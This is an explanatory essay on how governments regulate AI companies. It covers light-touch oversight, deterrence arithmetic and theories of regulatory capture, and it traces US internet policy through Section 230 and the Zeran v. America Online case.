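# Government Regulation of AI Companies and the Record of Light-Touch Oversight in Technology Markets

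## What does light-touch regulation mean, and how can it be judged?

Light-touch regulation is a policy of making few binding rules in advance. A government that follows it relies on markets, industry's own codes, and general law that agencies and courts apply after harm has happened. Many critics think governments were too soft on search engines, social networks and app stores, and expect them to be just as soft on AI companies. Others credit light oversight with much of the internet's success, and worry more that governments will regulate AI badly or too heavily.

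The argument centres on the handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a bill released by members of the US House of Representatives in June 2026 would require twice-yearly audits of four of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Laws usually define frontier developers by the computing power used to train their models, and sometimes by company revenue, so the companies covered can change.

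The harms that regulation is meant to prevent vary so much that one kind of rule is unlikely to suit them all. European Union law singles out general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks", and *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) gives damage to democratic processes and to public and economic security as examples. Other harms have already occurred. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into the social network X over its AI tool Grok, after manipulated sexually explicit images appeared on the platform (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) adds market concentration, corporate secrecy and surveillance to the list.

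"Light-touch" can be a recommendation or a criticism. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, uses it for rules that would meet the core concerns about AI without sacrificing innovation. In British finance, the term has had a bad reputation since the 2008 banking crisis, which exposed the weaknesses of the approach, according to *The Trajectory of Regulatory Reform in the UK*. Adair Turner, who then chaired the Financial Services Authority, told Prospect's *Shrinking the City* that the authority had inherited "a sort of 50-year long giant intellectual mistake". British banks had a dedicated regulator all along, so regulation can be light-touch even where an agency and a rulebook exist.

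### From no special rules to licensing

Governments' regulatory tools differ in how much they leave to the company. At the lightest end, an industry has no rules of its own. A bookshop needs no regulator's approval to open, but a customer who falls through a rotten floorboard can sue. Australia's Office of Impact Analysis, in its *Regulatory Impact Analysis Guide for Ministers' Meetings and National Standard Setting Bodies* (2023), lists this option as "no specific action", which leaves matters to the market, insurance, and general law such as negligence and breach of contract.

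Under self-regulation, an industry writes and enforces its own code. American film studios, for example, rate their films for age through their trade association, though no federal statute requires this. Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, observe that self-regulation often serves to dissuade an agency from imposing stricter rules. The Australian office considers self-regulation a good option where little is at stake if the market fails, but unsuitable where companies have no incentive to follow their own rules.

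A disclosure duty requires a company to publish information and relies on public pressure to change the company's behavior. Nutrition labeling rules, for example, require a manufacturer to state a food's sugar content but not to change the recipe. Carrigan and Harrington use the term management-based regulation for a similar approach, in which a company must identify its hazards and write a plan for dealing with them, as many food processors must. Some laws of this type do not require the company to carry out the plan. The main duty in the first American frontier AI laws, those of California and New York, combines disclosure with planning. The largest developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage severe risks from their models.

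Supervised standards go further. American stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the industry runs and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees. The agency also approves FINRA's work. Several heads of AI companies have praised the idea of a FINRA for AI. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it rests on nearly a century of federal securities law, which it enforces alongside industry standards. A government can also set the standard itself, by requiring a device, such as the seat belt, or a result, such as a limit on exhaust fumes.

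Licensing is the heaviest of the common tools because it requires a company to get permission before it acts, which most other rules do not. For example, a drug company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it.

In practice, governments mix these approaches. *The spectrum of regulatory models and its application to the digital economy*, a working paper by King, Cohen and colleagues for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, finds that governments increasingly set the objectives for digital markets and let private companies choose the means, under public oversight. Much of the dispute over AI is about how demanding that oversight should be.

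### Before the harm or after it

An ex ante rule binds a company before or while it acts, and an ex post rule imposes consequences after a harm or a breach. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, an encyclopedia article on the economics of enforcement, use the example of a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. The state can punish the company for using the tank, or wait and punish it only if there is a spill. In principle, both can deter equally well. The penalty for using the tank can be smaller because most substandard tanks never burst, which matters if the company could not afford to pay for a spill. But the state can measure the damage from a spill more easily than the danger of a given tank.

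Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between liability after harm occurs and rules set in advance: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, the first favours liability, because developers know their own models far better than officials do. The second and third favour rules in advance, because the damage from the worst outcomes people fear could exceed any company's assets, and the victims of a subtle harm may never trace it to a particular model. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell shows that either method alone falls short and that using both is generally better.

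Light-touch regulation relies mostly on ex post enforcement, so it can be no more effective than the agencies, courts and plaintiffs who have to act after something goes wrong.

### Who enforces the rules

In the United States, many agencies share that work. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices nationwide and shares enforcement of competition law with the Department of Justice. According to a memo on its own powers (FTC, 2025), it can demand documents and testimony, and issue a complaint when it has reason to believe that a company is breaking the law. The company can fight the case before an administrative judge, then before the commissioners, then in a federal appeals court. It can also settle by accepting a consent order, which imposes binding duties without an admission of liability.

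The FTC can generally get an order to stop a first unfair or deceptive act, but it cannot get a fine unless a trade regulation rule or special statute covers the act. A company that violates a final order, or knowingly breaks a trade regulation rule, owes a civil penalty for each violation, which the FTC must ask a federal court to impose. The agency may write these rules only for practices it has reason to think are prevalent, and only after offering hearings with some right of cross-examination.

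State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, enforce state consumer and competition law. Some now also have AI statutes to enforce, including the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois covered in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Private plaintiffs can sue for damages. Polinsky and Shavell explain that private suits are enough when victims know who hurt them, because those victims have the motive and the information to sue, but that society may need public investigators when the culprit is hard to identify. Judges have the final say on most of this because they impose the penalties and can overturn the orders.

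The European Union divides oversight by subject. Under its AI Act of 2024, only the European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to formally investigate and sanction their providers, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports. National regulators handle most other AI systems. Independent assessors designated by a national authority check high-risk systems before they go on sale, and a market surveillance authority can inspect and fine afterwards. National data protection authorities enforce privacy law, Marcelin notes, and cooperate on cross-border cases through a procedure known as the one-stop shop.

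### Missing, weak and idle rules

Under-regulation means less public control than the public interest calls for. People use the word for three situations that need different remedies.

Sometimes there is no rule at all, a complaint Ramzanali and Lenhart make about search engines, app stores, data brokers and cloud computing, all of which AI companies now build on. They also say that the United States has run up "regulatory debt" by stretching laws meant for other industries to cover new technologies. The term is modeled on "technical debt", which programmers use for the later rewriting that hasty code will require.

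Sometimes the rule is weak. For example, a law that requires a company to write a safety plan but lets it ignore the plan may change very little.

A sound rule can also go unenforced, as could happen with Europe's AI Act. EU member states had until August 2025 to name their national authorities and contact points, yet by March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27, according to Marcelin. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. These are warning signs, but they do not establish that anyone has broken the Act and gone unpunished.

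A new law will not help if the regulator lacks the staff to enforce the existing one. The *Australian Government Guide to Policy Impact Analysis* (2023) requires officials who want new regulation to describe how the government enforces any existing law on the subject and to explain why better enforcement would not be enough.

Critics often blame under-regulation on regulatory capture, an industry's influence over the people who make or enforce its rules. But they first have to show that the government regulated less than the public interest required. Officials usually judge this by net benefit. The Office of Impact Analysis tells them to always consider doing nothing, to recommend the option with the greatest net benefit, other things being equal, and not to treat a market failure as sufficient reason to intervene. Similarly, the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive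 Order 14215* (2025) restates a long-standing principle that American agencies should regulate only where a statute requires it or needs interpreting, or where there is a compelling public need, such as a material failure of private markets.

On either standard, the absence of rules does not prove under-regulation, as the bookshop example shows. A critic has to identify a harm that competition and general law leave uncorrected, and argue that a workable rule would have reduced it at an acceptable cost.

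Even then, people will disagree about what to count. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) reports that an October 2025 memo from the White House office that reviews regulations listed "increases in the scope of private freedom" among the benefits of deregulation that agencies need not quantify. Anyone who gives that benefit much weight will find less under-regulation than someone who counts only injuries and dollars. Uncertainty about the harm adds to the disagreement. Carrigan and Harrington point out that versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry, range from building in a margin of safety to stopping an activity on a small amount of doubt. Where experts dispute the size of a risk, as they do with catastrophic risks from AI, two people could agree on every known fact about a company and still disagree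 about whether the law is too lax.

### When does a fine deter?

One part of the question allows some arithmetic. The expected penalty is the size of a penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, reduced for delay. The core of the idea goes back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789, and the economist Gary Becker revived it in 1968. A company that cares only about money will refrain from a breach if

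*p* × *F* / (1 + *r*)^*t* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of punishment, *F* the fine, *t* the number of years until payment, *r* the yearly discount rate (how much less the company values a dollar for each year it can put off paying) and *G* the gain from the breach.

A hypothetical company stands to gain $1 billion by breaking a rule and has a one-in-four chance of being fined. An immediate fine would have to exceed $4 billion for its expected cost to outweigh the gain. If investigation and appeals take eight years and the company discounts future money at 10% a year, each dollar of the fine is worth about 47 cents today. The expected cost of a $4 billion fine then falls to about $470 million, less than half the gain. To offset the delay, the fine would have to grow by a factor of 2.14 (1.1 to the eighth power), to about $8.6 billion. If the law capped fines at $1 billion, the fine alone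 could not make the breach unprofitable, even if punishment were certain.

The test shows only whether a breach is profitable, which is a narrower question than whether the law is well designed. Polinsky and Shavell calculate the best fine as the harm to others divided by the chance of punishment, regardless of the company's gain. A company facing that fine breaks the law only when it gains more than everyone else loses, and on their assumptions such breaches are good for society overall. They also show that, because catching offenders costs money, the best policy leaves undeterred some breaches that do more harm than good. A profitable breach is therefore a reason to suspect that the public was badly served, but it isn't proof.

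The formula also shows why a regulator's budget can matter as much as the maximum fine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a case based on Indian data protection law, with illustrative figures in crore (units of ten million rupees). Compliance costs a company 10 crore a year. A breach that the regulator detects and punishes costs it 250 crore in fines and 100 crore in lost reputation. At a 15% chance of detection and punishment, non-compliance has an expected cost of 52.5 crore, so the company complies. It would comply at any chance above about 3%. Because fines are so large relative to the cost of compliance, the weak point is the regulator's capacity to detect breaches. That conclusion depends on the ratio of penalties to compliance costs, however. A frontier developer that had to hold back a profitable model for months to comply would give up far more,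 and a 3% chance of punishment might not deter it.

The simple sum leaves out several things that matter to companies. An order to withdraw or redesign a product can hurt a company more than a fine. Regulators can also make mistakes, either by punishing companies that obeyed the rules or by clearing companies that broke them. Polinsky and Shavell note that the first kind of mistake weakens deterrence, because obeying the rules then gives less protection from punishment.

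## Why do critics expect governments to regulate technology giants too little?

A legislature could write a missing rule, tighten a weak one or pay for more inspectors. Critics who doubt that it will draw on several theories about how governments work, most of which predate the technology giants. Not all of these theories predict light regulation. The most famous, George Stigler's, predicts that big companies will often welcome rules because rules can keep out their rivals.

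### Five companies against 300 million people

Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $400 million each and be worth $10 to each of 300 million people. The country would be better off with the rule, because its $3 billion in benefits would exceed its $2 billion in costs. The economist Mancur Olson published a theory in 1965 that explains why such a rule may fail anyway, and he later summarised it in *collective action* (Olson, 2008), an entry in a dictionary of economics.

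Each company has a good reason to lobby. If $20 million of lobbying would cut the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points, a company that paid for it could expect to save $40 million, even if the other four did nothing. If the same lobbying cost $60 million, no company would pay for it alone. But the five together could expect to save $200 million, and five companies can easily agree to split the bill.

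A citizen who stands to gain $10 from a rule has almost no reason to act. If writing to a senator raised the rule's chance of passing by one in a million, the letter would be worth a thousandth of a cent to the citizen. The public could raise $300 million for a campaign if everyone gave a dollar, but if the rule passed, each person would get the $10 whether or not they gave. Olson concludes that the incentive to act together shrinks as a group grows and disappears once the group is large enough. He points out that no major country has most of its consumers in an organisation that works mainly for consumers.

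Large groups do sometimes organise, but Olson says they need "selective incentives" to do so, which reward people who contribute or punish those who do not. Some unions make membership a condition of employment, for example, and professional associations offer their members journals, referrals and insurance. There is no obvious equivalent for everyone who would benefit from safer AI, though a charitable foundation can pay for a campaign that the beneficiaries would not fund themselves.

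The example also assumes that the five companies are the only organised group with a stake in the rule. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator for AI, lists several others. Schools and universities, healthcare, finance, lawyers and media companies all have economic interests that AI threatens. If they lobbied a regulator as hard as the developers did, then by Olson's logic the rules could end up too strict.

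### Rules that big companies want

Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, took from Olson the idea that a compact group of producers will organise better than consumers (ProMarket, 2021). He asked what an industry would do with that political advantage. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) treats regulation as something that industries buy from political parties with the votes and money the parties need. A voter who loses a few dollars to a bad policy will not find it worthwhile to study the issue. If a politician refuses favours to ten large industries, however, all ten will work to elect someone more willing to grant them.

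Stigler thought industries mostly want government to protect them from competitors, because cash subsidies attract newcomers who claim a share. American oil refiners had import quotas instead. These cost the public $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. Regulators also controlled who could enter a market. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking companies fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to 16,000 in 1959, while the freight they carried grew enormously.

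On this view, the main danger in AI regulation is a licensing system that the largest developers help to design. Suppose the rule in the earlier example also kept out newcomers who would have taken $600 million in profits from each of the five companies. Each company would then gain $200 million overall from the rule, and all five would lobby for it. Whether big companies fight a rule therefore depends on how it affects their rivals. The frontier AI laws of California and New York put their main duties on the largest developers, so they are poorly suited to keeping out small ones.

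Stigler concluded more than his evidence supported. In his main statistical test, he found that American states in the early 1930s set looser weight limits for trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where trucks posed less of a threat to railroads and where the roads were better. Those three factors accounted for half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He admitted that the results of a second test, on how early each state began to license particular occupations, were not robust. Another article in ProMarket, written fifty years after the paper, puts overclaiming first among the paper's five core weaknesses.

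The trucking case also shows an old industry using regulation against a new one. Texas and Louisiana halved the load limit for trucks that competed with trains by serving two or more railroad stations. People who expect governments to regulate AI too heavily could cite Stigler as easily as critics of Big Tech do.

According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman holds a milder version of the theory, in which a rule can both protect the public and help big companies. Large firms can afford the tests that American law requires for new drugs far more easily than small ones can. The 2010 banking reforms aimed to make banks safer, and their compliance costs drove many small banks out of business. A large AI developer's support for a safety rule is therefore a reason to examine the rule closely, but it does not show that the rule would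 harm the public.

Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in the 1980s why such rules often have respectable supporters. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers wanted the ban too, because it closed the legal shops for a day. The bootleggers profited from a ban that the Baptists justified on moral grounds, and the two groups did not need to conspire.

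The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies this theory to AI, casting safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere, but argues that the developers have a strong motive because they face fierce competition. It says quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80% since 2023, and that five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, with another ten close behind. Such competition makes the theory plausible for AI, but the institute does not name an AI law that a leading developer has won this way.

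### Two meanings of capture

People now identify Stigler's article with the phrase "regulatory capture", though he never used it there, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Later scholars widened the idea. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review distinguishes a narrow sense, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that oversee them, from a broad sense, in which special interests influence any kind of state intervention. In a 2013 book on preventing capture that he edited with David Moss, Daniel Carpenter wrote about "corrosive capture", in which an industry weakens the rules that bind it.

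Most critics of the technology giants have corrosive capture in mind. But most commentators on AI policy use "regulatory capture" in Stigler's sense, according to Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. So of two people who warn that AI companies will capture their regulators, one may want a stricter law and the other no law at all.

For either accusation, Wei and colleagues require evidence that a policy goes against the public interest and that industry influence produced it. They therefore exclude bad policies that officials came up with on their own and good policies that resulted from lobbying.

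### Officials who rely on the industry

A regulator might be too lenient even if no company bought any favours. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) lists subtler ways an industry can capture its regulators, including shared professional networks and the regulators' dependence on the industry for information.

AI companies know far more about their models than officials do, and they choose what to share. OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. The company's advantage is greatest where officials must prove danger before they can act. Drug regulators also know less than manufacturers, but they can be strict because a manufacturer has to prove that its drug is safe before selling it.

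The "revolving door", the movement of staff between government and the companies it regulates, can also weaken regulation. An official who hopes for a job in the industry may go easy on it, and a former official can use old contacts to lobby. Two experts in Wei and colleagues' study mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who had been critical of technology companies. After joining the French AI startup Mistral, O lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU's AI Act.

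The experts disagreed about how much the revolving door between government and industry matters in AI policy. It may not always help the industry. Companies pay well for people who understand demanding rules, which could give an ambitious official a reason to write them. A government that banned moves between the two would also find it harder to hire people who know how the technology works.

In Carpenter and Moss's book, the legal scholar James Kwak described a third route, which he called cultural capture. Regulators may come to share an industry's outlook because they see themselves as the same kind of people, look up to its leaders, or know them socially. Kwak used the idea to explain lax financial regulation. *Both eyes open* (2023) suggests a similar problem in AI, where regulators and companies recruit from the same pool of qualified people, which can lead to "group-think about what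 the risks are".

Interviewees mentioned the influence of status in seven of the interviews in Wei and colleagues' study, and one European expert spoke of politicians who want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Nobody suggested that regulators identify with AI companies in the way that Kwak thought financial regulators identified with banks. Cultural capture is also very hard to prove, because an official who has absorbed the industry's views looks much like one who weighed the evidence and decided that the industry was right.

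### Laws that arrive late

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. It can occur without any lobbying, because legislatures take years to pass a law and agencies take longer to write the detailed rules. By then, the product may have changed.

Enforcement can fall behind too. Wei and colleagues interviewed a foundation grantmaker who said that enforcers sometimes let technology companies break long-standing rules for ten years, because the enforcers did not understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to apply the rules online. The grantmaker was discussing advertisers who used Facebook to target housing advertisements by race.

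Dickinson (2026), a law professor, accepts much of this diagnosis in *Law Proofing the Future* but draws the opposite lesson. Dickinson points out that American agencies now face so many procedural hurdles that they often avoid updating their rules. A law written for today's AI could stay in force long after it stops making sense, locking in early designs and protecting incumbents. Dickinson would rather leave most problems to general law, arguing that "fraud is still fraud" whatever the technology. That is a good answer for fraud, but a weaker one for harms that victims could not trace to their source or that would cost more than the company owns, two of the conditions under which Shavell favoured rules in advance.

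David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a government can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but cannot yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is now known as the Collingridge dilemma.

Critics of light-touch regulation stress the second half of the dilemma, while Dickinson stresses the first. The dilemma implies that governments will make mistakes, but they will regulate too little only if they usually respond to uncertainty by waiting. Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct later. A duty to disclose information fits that advice better than a ban or a detailed technical standard, because it is easy to repeal and helps officials learn more about the harm.

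### Fear of losing the industry

Governments want the investment, jobs and tax revenue that technology companies bring. A company that can build its next data centre elsewhere may therefore get weaker rules without threatening to leave. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) report in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that German authorities discussed withdrawing laws to keep the country attractive to technology companies.

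Two countries might both prefer strict rules everywhere to loose rules everywhere. But if each can attract business by making its rules a little looser than the other's, both may end up with loose rules. An agreement could solve the problem if each country could check whether the other was keeping to it.

Companies regularly tell American policymakers that the country must avoid regulating general-purpose AI in order to win an "AI arms race" with China, according to Wei and colleagues. The argument assumes that regulation would appreciably slow American companies, that China would not adopt similar rules, and that falling behind would be worse than the harm the rules prevent. A government that accepted all three claims after careful thought would not be captured, even if its decision pleased the companies. In a large market, a company's threat to leave is weaker than it may sound, because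 a company that moves away must still follow the local rules to sell there.

### How to tell the theories apart

Several of these theories could be true at once, but they predict different things.

| Theory | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Collective action | Companies outspend the public and win most often on obscure rules | Costly rules pass against a united industry, with no organised group behind them |
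| Protection from rivals | Big companies support licences and expensive standards, and fewer newcomers enter | Big companies fight rules that would hurt small rivals more |
| Bootleggers and Baptists | Safety groups and leading developers back the same bills | The two usually take opposite sides |
| Dependence on information | Rules resemble what companies already do, especially where officials cannot test models themselves | Agencies with their own experts are no stricter than the rest |
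| Revolving door | Officials who later join the industry were more lenient than their colleagues | They were equally strict, or stricter |
| Cultural capture | Officials play down the same risks as the industry, with nothing to gain personally | Officials from industry backgrounds judge risks as others do |
| Pacing problem | Rules arrive after the harm has spread and fit older products, whoever lobbied | Rules are in force and up to date before serious harm occurs |
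| Competition between states | Governments loosen their rules when rivals do | Governments keep strict rules while rivals loosen theirs |

A company's public position on a bill is poor evidence because Olson's theory can explain opposition and Stigler's can explain support, as the first two rows show. A fair test requires deciding beforehand who would gain from the rule, then checking whether the companies behaved accordingly.

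### What experts on AI policy fear

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts on AI policy, including current and former congressional staffers, academics and people at think tanks. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using AI policy against their competitors.

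Two of those three doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers did not yet have a successful business to protect. The other thought that legal barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. The first reason is now outdated, since the leading developers sell their models on a huge scale. The second still partly answers the R Street Institute's argument, because a newcomer that can raise a billion dollars can probably afford the compliance staff.

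The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which were most relevant. Agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers discuss and how, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and the selective release of information in 9.

Some experts worried that companies' voluntary safety policies were setting the agenda for regulation. Anthropic published such a policy in 2023, and the first American laws on frontier AI later made publishing a safety framework their main requirement. Officials' dependence on the industry for ideas could explain this, but sensible lawmakers might also start from a practice that already exists and seems to work.

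Most of the experts did not believe that American AI policy was captured at the time, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it was. Interviews are a good way to learn about private dinners and phone calls that leave no public record, but they cannot show how often such contacts change a law. These experts were not a random sample, the list may have prompted some of their answers, and they spoke before the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI. They also named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they might not agree on which policies were against the public interest.

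The study's figures on lobbying fit Olson's theory well. Industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. In the same year, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials registered were with industry. These figures measure how hard the companies tried to influence policy, but not how much they got.

### Counting capture in the news

Birhane and colleagues looked for capture in news coverage. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss reports about AI regulation, and the team drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture in five categories. The researchers then read 100 articles and marked every mechanism they found. They counted 249 instances, and 89 of the articles contained at least one.

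The total depends heavily on which articles the team chose. Twenty-five came from a private forum where researchers shared news stories, and the team deliberately selected ones about regulation and capture. The other 75 came from Reuters, mostly from around the time of three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles and 3% of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%. The team searched Reuters for stories on AI policy and kept only those with certain words in their titles, including "regulat", "Musk" and "OpenAI", so the Reuters articles were not a random sample of AI news either.

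The categories were also hard to apply. Two researchers read each of the 100 articles separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, which is reasonable, but another team using the same list might well arrive at a different final count.

The list is also much broader than the usual meaning of capture, since it includes hyping a technology and disregarding existing laws. A company that breaks a privacy law has not captured the regulator, although the regulator's failure to respond might be a sign that someone has. The researchers also recorded "narratives" that they say companies and officials use to justify capture. The most common, found in 16% of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Dickinson believes something similar and defends it at length, but the method cannot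 separate sincere arguments from self-serving ones.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs, and that their results cannot show whether any of these mechanisms changed a regulation. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. Their catalogue is a useful guide to what to look for, but the count of 249 does not support that conclusion. A study would have to compare particular rules before and after companies tried to change them to show how often the companies succeeded.

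### What companies tell regulators in writing

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) more directly tested the theory that companies overwhelm officials with technical material. If they do, it should be visible in the comments they submit when an American agency asks for the public's views. The researchers gathered 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the sources each one cited.

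In comments of equal length, businesses cited less than half as many sources as universities and civil society groups did, and only individuals cited fewer. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. Thirty-eight organisations accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and only ten of them were businesses. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

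That is evidence against one narrow version of the theory. The study counted trade associations separately, and they cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did, so companies may leave the detailed work to them. The study also did not examine whether the comments had any effect. Tran and colleagues review earlier research on other American regulations, which is divided on that question. Some studies found that businesses have an outsized influence on final rules. Another study, of 854 rules, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

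Tran and colleagues left out comments of less than two pages, and more than 8,000 of those came from individuals. Thousands of people evidently do write to the government about AI, which is slightly surprising given Olson's argument, because most of them have too little to gain personally to justify the effort. Their comments may not change much, since earlier research found that mass campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules.

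The few citations from businesses could even fit the theory that officials depend on companies for information, because a developer that wanted to withhold information from regulators would have no reason to send them many sources. Testing this would require comparing what companies tell regulators with what the companies know internally, and public comments show only the former.

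## How did the United States come to leave internet companies largely alone?

American officials settled much of the country's internet policy between 1996 and 1998. The big businesses of the day were telephone and media companies that often wanted tighter control of the internet, so officials did not think of the policy as a favour to big business. Werbach (2020), in *An Endless Spiral of Connectivity?*, recalls that telephone carriers asked for per-minute fees on dial-up connections and media companies for strict copyright enforcement. The Clinton administration wanted government back doors in strong encryption. Kevin Werbach, who worked on internet policy at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telephone and broadcasting regulator, considers the outcome "far from foreordained".

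### Two libel cases and Section 230

President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act on 8 February 1996. Most of it concerned telephone, cable and broadcasting companies, but it also included measures to protect children online, called the Communications Decency Act. One of these became Section 230, which gives websites and other online services broad immunity from lawsuits over what their users post.

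The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) traces the law to two libel cases. A newspaper that repeats a libel is normally as liable as the person who wrote it, while a newsstand is liable only if it knew of the libel or had reason to know. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe, an early online service, like a newsstand because it had no editorial control over the forum where the statements appeared. In 1995 a New York court treated a similar service, Prodigy, like a newspaper. Prodigy used screening software and "Board Leaders" to remove offensive messages, and the court held that this made it the publisher of the messages it left up. Together, the rulings gave services that feared lawsuits a reason not to moderate at all.

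Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wanted to reverse that incentive. Their law, Section 230, reflects this aim in its U.S. Code heading, "Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material." Its two main parts bar courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and from holding it liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. A service remains responsible for content it helps to create.

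Cox also wanted to keep the federal government from regulating what people post. The House version of the bill stated that the act gave the FCC no authority over the internet, but House and Senate negotiators removed that statement. The final law declares a policy of keeping the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation" but does not forbid Congress or the FCC to change that policy.

The same Congress made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online, but the Supreme Court struck that down in 1997. In 1998 Congress passed another law, with penalties of up to $50,000 and six months in prison for operators of commercial websites that gave minors access to harmful material. The courts blocked it before it took effect. America's light regulation of the internet thus came partly from judges applying the First Amendment, against the wishes of elected politicians.

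### How the courts widened the law

In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. It instructed buyers to call "Ken" at the home number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with the advertisement. Zeran could not change his number because he ran a business from home. He complained to AOL repeatedly, but more advertisements appeared, and by the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes.

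Zeran sued AOL, arguing that Section 230 stopped courts from treating the company as a publisher, like a newspaper, but not as a distributor, like a newsstand. AOL had known about the hoax since his first call. A federal appeals court rejected his argument in *Zeran v. America Online* (Wilkinson, 1997). Judge Wilkinson held that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so Section 230 protected AOL even after it knew about the posts.

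Wilkinson worried that if every complaint could make services liable, they would delete any post that drew one. Suppose a post earns a service one cent in advertising, and each complaint carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $50,000 lawsuit. Keeping the post after a complaint has an expected cost of $50, so the service will delete it whether or not the complaint is true. Anyone could then silence a critic for free. Wilkinson added that services would stop screening posts, because whatever they learned by screening could expose them to more lawsuits.

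His own rule creates a different problem, because a service that knows a post is false and is causing someone $10,000 of damage saves no legal costs by removing it. The service may still remove the post to please its users and advertisers, as Congress was counting on it to do.

The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 1998, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc*, and other appeals courts largely adopted Wilkinson's reasoning. They applied Section 230 to companies as different as Google, Amazon and Craigslist, and often used its first part to protect decisions to remove posts as well as to keep them. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2020 that a modest reading of the text was "a far cry from what has prevailed in court". Brookings' *Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230* blames Congress for drafting an ambiguous law and the lower courts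 for overlooking the ambiguity.

This went further than ordinary light-touch regulation, which leaves victims free to sue. Zeran could not win damages from AOL, and the person who posted the advertisements was anonymous. For harms like his, the United States had made it harder for victims to get compensation without adding a rule to prevent the harm.

### The Clinton administration's plan

*Digital Tornado* (Werbach, 1997), a staff paper the FCC published in March 1997, became one of the policy's founding texts. It describes the internet as a feedback loop. Computers and connections get cheaper, so more people go online. Each new user makes the network more useful to everyone else, which attracts money and talent, and competition turns these into better and cheaper services. Werbach calls limited government intervention "a major reason" for the internet's rapid growth in the United States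 and recommends continuing it.

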